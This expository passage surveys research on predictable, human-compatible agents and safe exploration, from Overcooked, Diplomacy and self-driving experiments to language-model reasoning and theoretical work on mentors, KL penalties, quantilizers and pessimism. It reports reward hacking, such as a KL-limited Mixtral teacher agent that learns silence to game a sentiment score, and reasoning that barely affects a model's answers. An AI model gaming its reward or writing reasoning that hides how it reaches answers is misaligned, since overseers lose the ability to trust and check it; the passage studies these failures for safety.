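The four-action example shows how the two differ. The agent that acts at random 4% of the time is easy to predict, since guessing A is right 97 times in 100, but it loses 10 on one step in a hundred. A second agent chooses between A and B by coin flip. Half of all guesses about it are wrong, but it never earns less than 0.5. Go programs resemble the second agent, since an opponent may not foresee the next move but knows it will be legal and probably good.

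Someone who only receives the result of an agent's work can manage by knowing the range of what the agent might do, but a person acting at the same time as the agent, in the same kitchen or on the same road, also needs to anticipate what it will do.

### Sharing a kitchen

For the standard experiment on this, Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and serve it. Both receive the same reward for each serving.

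Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to fail here because the agent plans for its partner's best reply, and in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both of them. In their small example, the agent aims for 8 points, but the pair gets 1 when the partner does something else. In a competitive game such as Go, the agent also plans for the best reply, but an opponent's mistake can only help it. In the competitive version of the example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs.

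The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of agents that played one another. They also split the recorded games between people, about 16 for each kitchen, into halves and trained an imitation policy on each half. They used reinforcement learning to train a third kind of agent to cook with the first imitation policy. The second imitation policy stood in for a human partner in the tests.

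The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even a plain imitation policy. The agent trained with an imitated partner did much better with the stand-in. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with an imitated partner did better than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In some kitchens it also did significantly better than two people playing together.

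In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would circulate in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The rules don't favour either direction, but two copies of an agent settle on one during training, and a person who arrives later doesn't know which.

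These agents behaved consistently, and may well have been more regular than a human cook. That probably explains why the gap was smaller with real people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues guess that people worked out the agents' habits during the game. In the smallest kitchen, for example, the agents kept to one route to the serving counter, and a player could learn to stay out of the way. An unfamiliar convention causes the most trouble at the first meeting, so the chance to learn it later helps little if that meeting is at a road junction.

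Carroll and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. A partner that imitates humans behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with one may expose the agent to more situations. They think this is unlikely because agents trained in a population had the same trouble, but they don't rule it out.

Later researchers have tried to get the benefit from variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents an agent trained to cope with many conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to score higher than an expert human partner did, by a margin that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied surroundings. In its test, 73 people played with each of six kinds of agent,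 and the paper reports that its own method coordinated best.

Training an agent with varied partners helps it work with people only if the partners' behaviour includes what people actually do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup. Self-play partners that maximise the reward therefore all make onion soup, however many there are and however much they differ otherwise. An agent trained with them spoils the plan of a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomatoes.

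Another remedy is to inform the person without changing the agent. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds a display to Overcooked that shows the agent's predicted next moves as a trail of arrows. The display is meant to help the person anticipate the agent, and would let the agent keep an unusual convention as long as the predictions were accurate.

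### Diplomacy with and without allies

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Researchers have mostly studied a version without conversation, where players can signal to each other only through their moves. All players give orders at the same time, and a unit's support for another player's attack works only if it matches the attack exactly. Two allies with different sensible plans may therefore achieve nothing together.

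Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human games. Exploration is hard in Diplomacy because a player often has more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn. In one example position, only two of Austria's actions would dislodge a French unit, and random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore explores by starting from actions it already rates well and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. This worked much better than trying random combinations.

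In a two-player version, DORA averaged 87% of the points over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. The results were different in the seven-player game, where the tests below put one agent against six copies of another, so an equal player would score 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent built on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the "human-started" agent by self-play, starting from networks that had learned from human games.

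| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% |

The most informative comparison is between the two DORA runs, which used the same program with different random numbers. Neither can have been much weaker than the other, yet each did badly among copies of the other, apparently because they had learned different conventions. Conventions matter less when the opponents are poor players. DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates people.

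The two versions of the game had the same map and rules, and DORA explored both by the same method. In the two-player version, where there is nobody to cooperate with, DORA's lack of information about human habits did little or no harm to its play. In the seven-player version, that lack hurt its play more than all its self-play helped.

### How human-regularised training works

A year later, many of the same researchers repaired this. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept most of DORA's training but tied the search to human play:

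1. A network learns to predict people's moves from recorded games. This imitation policy then stays fixed.
2. The agent plays against itself. In each position, a second network proposes plausible actions for every player, and a third estimates how good the resulting positions are.
3. A search runs through many rounds. In each round, every player draws a number λ at random, which sets the strength of a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy, and then picks an action. The search updates its estimate of how well each action does against what the others picked.
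4. The second and third networks train on the results of the search, and the cycle repeats.
5. In a real game, the agent runs the same search for all seven players but chooses its own action with a weak penalty.

Suppose people choose between two moves and play one of them only 1% of the time, although it would raise their expected score by 5 percentage points. Once the search has settled, a player with λ = 0.1 plays that move about 1.6% of the time, a player with λ = 0.01 plays it 60% of the time, and a player with λ = 0.0001 plays it practically always. Drawing λ at random therefore lets the agent practise with players ranging from those who follow human habit to those who mostly pursue points, though all of them favour the moves people make at least slightly.

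The last step separates the agent's model of other players from its own behaviour. The agent assumes that the others will play roughly like people, and looks for the strongest reply. A simpler agent, BRBot, was trained only to beat players who follow the imitation policy exactly. Bakhtin and colleagues think their method does better because imitation policies blunder more often than people do, so an agent trained against these policies learns to rely on the blunders.

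Four agents played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The two versions of the new agent, Diplodocus, were trained with different ranges of λ, which never went below 0.01 for "High" but went down to 0.0001 for "Low".

| Player | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
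|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-rated person | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

DORA came 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large, and the same ordering appeared in many more games between programs.

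Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. Each named one of the Diplodocus versions as the strongest agent, the most human-like, and the one they would most like to work with. But they disagreed about the details. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another found it very weak. A third wrote that it signalled alliances in human ways but also made some moves that were stronger than a person's and that you would not expect from a person. So it could surprise an expert with a single move and still be an ally that expert could understand.

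One expert also warned that Diplodocus-Low seemed quite predictable in what made it change alliances, and that an opponent could exploit this. Because the game mixes cooperation with competition, predictability helps an agent's opponents as well as its allies.

### Driving among people

Traffic combines both situations. The edge of the road stays where it is whatever other drivers do, but who goes first through a narrow gap depends on what each driver expects of the other. Exploring on real roads is dangerous, so nearly all of this research takes place in simulators.

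Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, has tested what exploration adds to imitation when human examples are scarce. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The researchers used another program to estimate how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss, so they could test separately on the hardest 1%.

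The method adds a reward to ordinary imitation. The reward only penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and the car learns everything else about good driving from people. Imitation and reward both guide the policy in scenes similar to many in the recordings, but the policy relies mostly on the reward in scenes with few similar recordings. On the hardest scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. It also had fewer failures than reinforcement learning alone, which produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration because a penalty for crashing doesn't give a car any reason to drive smoothly.

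The other cars in these tests replayed recorded movements, so they looked human-driven but could not react or negotiate.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, studied the drawbacks of unfamiliar driving more directly. They trained cars by self-play in 200 short traffic scenes. Each car earned a reward only for reaching its destination in time, and was removed from the scene if it crashed or went off the road. A second version also had a KL penalty that kept it close to an imitation policy trained on just 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then tested every policy in 10,000 new scenes, first with the policy driving all the cars and then with it driving one car among replayed human traffic.

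| Policy and traffic | Reached goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, among copies | 49.2% | 15.5% | 14.1% |
| Imitation, among recorded people | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Plain self-play, among copies | 85.7% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Plain self-play, among recorded people | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with penalty, among copies | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Self-play with penalty, among recorded people | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

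Agents trained with plain self-play left the road least often. Moving them into human traffic hardly changed that, but it tripled their collision rate. They can learn to stay on the road without seeing a person drive, because this requires no coordination with other drivers. Avoiding other cars depends partly on habits that an agent shares with its copies but not with people, such as how close to pass. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that a car surrounded by copies of itself may drive much closer to them than human reaction times would allow.

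The penalty roughly halved the collisions in human traffic and made the policy leave the road only slightly more often. On the training scenes, it cut the average distance from the human drivers' paths by about 60% and lowered the success rate by about one percentage point. The policy with the penalty still collided about as often as the imitation policy, but it reached its destination far more often. The collision figures are probably too high for all the policies, because the recorded cars can't react, whereas real drivers would often brake to avoid a collision.

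The policy could learn from flawed human data. The researchers had to infer steering and acceleration from imperfect position data, so replaying the recorded actions in the simulator sent cars off the road more than 12% of the time. The policy trained with the penalty went off the road only 2–4% of the time on the same training scenes, because the reward outweighed the bad examples when they led to mistakes that lowered the task reward.

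*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) suggests that a small amount of human data can have a large effect on how agents behave. It combines 30 minutes of human driving with about 60 years of simulated experience. The human driving, only 0.04% of the data set it came from, markedly improved coordination with simulated human drivers. Cars trained with it waited for others to pass in situations where cars trained without it might thread through narrow gaps.

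The main evidence that a policy can learn to drive without human data comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025). The paper reports that Gigaflow's policy, trained entirely by self-play, outperformed earlier systems in recorded scenes with human drivers. The policy also averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, a figure cited in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). That figure is less relevant to predictability because the other drivers in the simulation were copies of the policy.

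Plain self-play agents collided often in Cornelisse and Vinitsky's tests, so Gigaflow must have done something differently. The difference may be scale or variety. Gigaflow randomised the conditions of its simulations, according to *TerraZero* (2026), and used a single network to drive all the road users, with different settings that changed how each behaved, according to *SHRED* (2026). An agent that has met many styles of driving has less reason to rely on one convention, as in the later Overcooked experiments. None of these papers isolates that effect, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

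Researchers still disagree about whether to tie self-play to human data. *SPACeR* (2025) credits Gigaflow with robust driving but warns that policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. *TerraZero* objects that penalising driving that differs from humans' keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, when self-play could explore beyond it. Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more probably varies within a single journey. A car could benefit from a better way to recover from a skid even if no driver has used it, but a new convention for four-way junctions helps only if other drivers know it too.

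*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow that changed the training process and did not match the original's performance. The eventual aim is to have the cars drive in Tartu, Estonia, so the paper also examines which traffic rules they learned and where they drive differently from people. A low collision rate among copies of the same agent would not show either of these.

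### Reasoning that people can follow

A language model that solves problems for someone usually writes out its reasoning before the answer. The model doesn't need to coordinate its movements with the person's, but people may want to read its reasoning to check the answer or see what the model is about to do. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores only the answer, so the reasoning can take any form that leads to a correct one.

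Training can change how a model writes out its reasoning, as happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a base model and, without first giving it worked examples to imitate, rewarded it for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people found the result easier to read.

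Mixing languages is a convention that suits the model but not its readers, much like the one in the ring-shaped kitchen. Correcting it did little harm, presumably because a proof works about equally well in any single language.

Readable reasoning may still have little to do with the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested separately whether a model's reasoning affects its answer and whether someone else could check that reasoning. For the first test, they cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives its final answer the same probability however early the cut comes, the reasoning has had no effect. For the second, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the original question and once without.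 If the second model reaches the same answer both times, the reasoning counts as sufficient.

The sufficiency test checks only whether the two answers agree, so reasoning can pass with steps missing. A low score is more informative than a high one, because it means the reasoning is too vague to point to any particular answer.

Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell for 19 of them and its sufficiency fell for 17, so on each measure training made the reasoning worse for nearly half the kinds of puzzle. For 18 kinds, the reasoning ended up with almost no influence, which means the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. In one task, which involves a series of changes to a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids.

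They then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where both scores had ended up low, it was about as accurate as when trained with reasoning. On the others, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points. So the model tended to write empty reasoning where it didn't need any, which is less worrying than hidden reasoning on hard problems would be. The two scores reliably improved only on puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and a larger one may be able to solve harder problems without written reasoning.

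Two remedies worked. In the first, the model imitated a few worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. The researchers tried this on eight kinds of puzzle where the influence and sufficiency scores had both been near zero. With 64 explanations, influence rose from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from under 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy also rose, because the explanations taught the model how to approach the puzzles.

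The second remedy needs no examples. It gives the model an extra reward for reasoning that scores well on one of the two measures. Training on either measure generally improved the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues removed any restatement of the question and checked the results again. The improvement remained. On puzzles the model could hardly ever solve, the extra reward made the reasoning more concrete but did not reliably make the answers more accurate.

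## Theory of safe exploration: mentors, penalties and pessimism

Under the optimistic rule, the agent in the four-action example takes D once and then avoids it. Avoiding D afterward doesn't help if the first try destroys the agent. Theorists have proved that an agent with no reliable knowledge of its world can't, in general, find every good option without eventually taking an action like D. They propose methods that either give the agent a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that can choose actions in its place, or keep the agent close to a policy that people already trust.

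### Why thorough exploration ends badly

The negative result comes from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any environment that a program could simulate, the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible from its current position shrinks to zero over time. This is a fairly weak requirement, because an agent stuck in a pit it cannot escape still counts as optimal.

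The demand is still enough to leave the agent destroyed or incapacitated. By the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent will never again have a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible chance. So if the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. In the real world, becoming unable to destroy itself would mean a great loss of ability. Cohen and colleagues point out that even a pen gives a patient in a psychiatric hospital the means of self-destruction.

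For the proof, suppose an agent has tried some plan 1,000 times without success and gives it up for good. Suppose there is also a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 1,001st trial, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart because it never makes that trial. In the second environment, it would always remain one trial away from that reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.

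An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to try every plan a program could describe infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans has even a small fixed chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent will eventually be destroyed.

The theorem assumes that the agent can't get near-perfect reward forever in the real environment. If it could, it would lose almost nothing by ignoring the imaginary paradise, so it could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues note that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including one that uses Thompson sampling, try everything even when this assumption fails.

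Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Every mistake can then be undone, so trying everything does no lasting harm. Go-Explore's saved games and the island that reset every hour nearly met this assumption, but driving on a road does not. Cohen and colleagues warn that a method designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically elsewhere, because its design assumes that no mistake is irreversible.

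The theorem gives no estimate of how soon the disaster comes, and it applies only to agents that never rule anything out. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, but an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to.

An agent can also stop exploring because it calculates that another trial isn't worthwhile. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that this second action will never give a reward. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it raises that probability to 102 in 103. For an agent that cares mainly about the next ten steps or so, another trial isn't worth losing the 0.5. This agent might miss a permanent improvement, which Cohen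 and colleagues consider reasonable given the alternative.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The same paper presents an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. At other times the mentor chooses, and this happens more often when Mentee expects to learn a lot from it, measured by how far its beliefs about the world and about the mentor would shift. Mentee has a finite amount to learn, so the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. By then Mentee can predict how much reward it would get by following the mentor, and it would change its plan if it were getting less. In the long run it therefore gets at least as much reward as the mentor.

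Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor chose only about 7% of Mentee's moves.

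Few real mentors would know about every danger, as this one did. But a mentor doesn't have to be good at the task or to recognise danger in someone else's plan. Cohen and colleagues see this as an advantage over a supervisor who vetoes risky actions. Some dangerous sequences of actions may be so complicated and strange that a person would never think of them, and the person may also miss the danger when an agent proposes them.

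The safety claim applies only to Mentee's exploration. When Mentee instead follows the plan it thinks best, a wrong belief about an unfamiliar square can still take it into a trap.

### What a KL penalty does to rare actions

Developers of language models more often rely on a KL penalty, which needs no mentor during training. The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy has an exact formula:

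$$\pi^\star(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}.$$

Each action keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z$ makes the results sum to one. To see why this is best, solve the formula for $r(a)$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star)$$

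for any policy $\pi$. The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the agent can do no better than $\pi^\star$. The human-regularised Diplomacy agents weigh their moves in the same way, with λ in place of β.

The table below uses the imitator from the four-action example as the reference policy, which gives C and D a probability of 0.001 each. The left half uses the true rewards. In the right half, the scoring program wrongly gives D the same 0.9 as C, although D's true reward is still −10.

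| β | Probability of C, D scored correctly | Average true reward | Probability of C and of D, D scored like C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 0.60 | 2.1% each | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 30.6% | 0.69 | 23% each | −1.8 |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 0.90 | 50% each | −4.5 |

When the scores are correct, the penalty works well. Weakening it makes a rare action the usual one, and D almost disappears. With the scoring error, every setting in the table does worse than plain imitation, which earns 0.58. The formula uses only an action's score and its probability under the reference policy, and the error makes C and D the same in both. The penalty therefore either suppresses the discovery and the disaster equally or allows both.

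The designers could rule out D by using the person's true policy as the reference instead of the imitator's, but that would also rule out C. The person gives both actions a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

### A cap on every action

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that doesn't depend on how high an action scores. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, ranks actions by score and keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the trusted policy's probability. It then picks among them at random, in proportion to their probabilities under that policy. An action can therefore become at most 1/q times as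 likely as under the trusted policy.

In the example, with q at 0.1 and the imitator as the trusted policy, the quantilizer takes C 1% of the time and A otherwise if the scores are correct. If D is wrongly scored like C, the quantilizer takes each of them 1% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.50. That loss is small compared with the loss under the KL penalty at β = 0.05, but the quantilizer also rarely takes C. Reducing q to 0.01 would raise C to 10%, but with the scoring error it would raise D to 10% as well.

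The difference between a quantilizer and a KL penalty is clearest when the scoring error is large. Suppose the scoring program gave D a score of 2. At β = 0.05, the agent with the KL penalty would take D practically every time, because the exponential factor has no upper limit. The quantilizer with q at 0.1 would still take it 1% of the time. Designers can set the quantilizer's limit before they know how wrong the scores might be.

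*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the guarantee that Taylor proved. If the harm that the score leaves out averages k under the trusted policy, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. In the example, the faulty score overstates D by 10.9 and the imitator takes D once in 1,000 steps, so k is 0.0109. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's average harm is at most 0.109, and in this case it equals that limit. Given only this information, no other strategy has a better guarantee.

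The guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far the score can understate an action's value. Without that limit, the trusted policy's hidden benefits could cancel its hidden harms on average, and selecting by score might keep the harms and discard the benefits. Carey shows that if the errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee.

The cap also applies to each choice separately. If an agent quantilizes three steps in a row, with q at 0.1 each time, a particular sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely. Treating the whole plan as one choice prevents this.

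Carey's own experiments gave mixed results. He used three simulated tasks with misleading scores, and an ordinary reinforcement learner exploited the score in each. In one, a hopping robot scored for leaning forward learned to fall over. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 beat imitation by a wide margin on that task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applied only to pinball. It also assumes an ideal quantilizer, whereas Carey's were neural networks trained to imitate the best-scoring demonstrations, which they copied imperfectly.

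### When the reference policy is a learned copy

Developers use a model trained to predict the person's policy as the reference, because they don't have the true policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that in some cases an agent can stay close to such a model and still behave in ways the person never would.

The reason is that KL divergence depends on the direction of measurement. In the four-action example, the divergence from the person to the imitator is about 0.002, because the imitator is almost exactly right about A and B, the only actions the person takes. The divergence from the imitator to the person is infinite, because the imitator sometimes takes C and D. Training makes the first divergence small but doesn't control the second. An agent that copied the imitator exactly would therefore receive no penalty, even though its divergence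 from the person would be infinite.

A better imitator doesn't necessarily solve this. When a situation is new, a careful imitator should admit that it doesn't know what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would in fact never take. Cohen and colleagues prove how much an agent can gain from this when the imitator is an ideal reasoner. It considers every program that might have produced the person's behaviour, and gives a program half as much initial weight for each extra bit of length. The argument runs as follows:

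1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions.
2. Add an instruction to it: once a certain event has happened, do whatever earns the most reward.
3. If that event has never happened, the longer program has predicted every past action just as well as the original.
4. Suppose the added instruction takes 30 bits. The longer program then has 2⁻³⁰, or about a billionth, of the original's weight.
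5. When the event does happen, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of about one in a billion.

An agent with a KL penalty can still switch to behaviour that had a one-in-a-billion chance. Making something n times as likely adds at most ln n nats (units of KL divergence), so this switch adds about 21 nats. That amount counts only once, however long the agent continues the behaviour afterwards. More demonstrations barely help, because they only use up the simplest new events, and the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

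To test part of this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations with a student. The teacher and the student both started from Mixtral, a base model near the state of the art at the time. A separate program gave the agent a reward from 0 to 1 based on how positive the student's replies sounded. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats.

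With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the agent, as teacher, sent empty messages, the student did too, and the scoring program rated each empty reply as neutral, which earned a steady 0.5. The agent used most of its budget early to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it only partly managed to stay silent, though it used nearly the whole budget trying.

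A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. The researchers didn't have Mixtral's training data to check, but they doubt that even one in 22,000 of the relevant conversations in it had a teacher who kept saying nothing. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the people the model had learned from.

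With the same total budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral above the 20-nat agents 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

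A condescending silence is far less serious than the catastrophes the theorem is about, and the paper acknowledges that both Mixtral and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment supports the claim that a trained agent can seek out simple behaviour to which its reference model assigns low probability. It doesn't test the claim that strategies for earning near-maximal reward are simple in general.

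The paper argues that a different measure of distance wouldn't solve the problem. It proves that if the limit were on the total probability the agent can move from one action to another, the agent would move the full amount allowed to the highest-scoring actions. With a 5% limit, an agent that wrongly scored D highest could take D 5% of the time, even if the reference were the person's exact policy. A KL penalty would at least keep the probability of D at zero in that case.

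### An imitator that leaves gaps

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the imitator. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

Suppose, for example, that the set contains two models of the person in the four-action example.

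| | A | B | C | D | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.900 | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.001 | |
| Second model | 0.880 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 | |
| Cautious imitator | 0.880 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |

If one of the models in the set matches the person exactly, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so a limit on the first divergence also limits the second. The paper describes this change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

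The requests for help become rarer over time. The cubed probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many steps, so the agent can't keep asking 1% of the time forever. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model. An obvious attempt is to train several models and take the lowest probability, but the paper expresses reluctance to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method also rules out C along with D, and the paper acknowledges that keeping an agent from radically inhuman behaviour could limit what it achieves.

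### Expecting the worst from anything new

An agent can also be cautious about the world instead of about what a person would do. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe one that works like this:

1. The agent ranks its models of the world by how probable it thinks they are, and keeps the top ones until they cover, say, 95% of its belief.
2. It judges every plan by the model in that set where the plan does worst.
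3. It picks the plan with the best worst case.
4. Before acting, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its beliefs. If the mentor would do better there than the agent's worst case, by a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.
5. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible reward.

Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. But it is also cautious when choosing its own actions. For any event in a very broad class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will probably never be the first to cause that event. They don't need to describe the event, or even to have thought of it.

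The proof replaces the imaginary paradise from the negative result with an imaginary hell, a version of the true world model in which all rewards are zero forever once the event happens. Until the event happens, this model fits the agent's experience exactly as well as the true one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in its set of models. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst case of zero. The agent prefers any plan with a better worst case, and if there isn't one, the mentor takes over.

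The necessary pessimism can be extreme. The probability of failure is at most

$$\frac{1-b}{c\,w},$$

where $b$ is the share of belief the agent takes into account, $w$ is the weight it initially gives the true model, and $c$ is the weight of the changed model relative to the true one. Suppose $w$ is one in a thousand and $c$ is one in a million. To keep the probability of failure below 1%, the agent has to consider all but one part in 100 billion of its belief. Cohen and Hutter point out that $w$ would be much larger if the agent first watched the mentor for a while, but $c$ stays small for any event that takes a long program to describe.

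The pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. It does better by choosing more reliably among the mentor's own actions, which is the most modest of the three ways to go beyond imitation.

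### Golden handcuffs

A simpler design produces the same kind of caution by changing what rewards the agent believes are possible. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which starts out believing that they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designers. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects more of the same as long as nothing unfamiliar happens. In an unfamiliar situation, it can't rule out −L, and it has little to gain from the risk because its rewards are already near the top of the range it considers possible.

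At each step t, the agent does the following:

1. If a mentor is partway through a turn, the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent works out the best average reward it can expect, counting later rewards for less. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
3. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, a mentor picked at random starts a turn that lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where γ is the factor by which each further step into the future reduces a reward's value.
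4. If no mentor is in charge, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.

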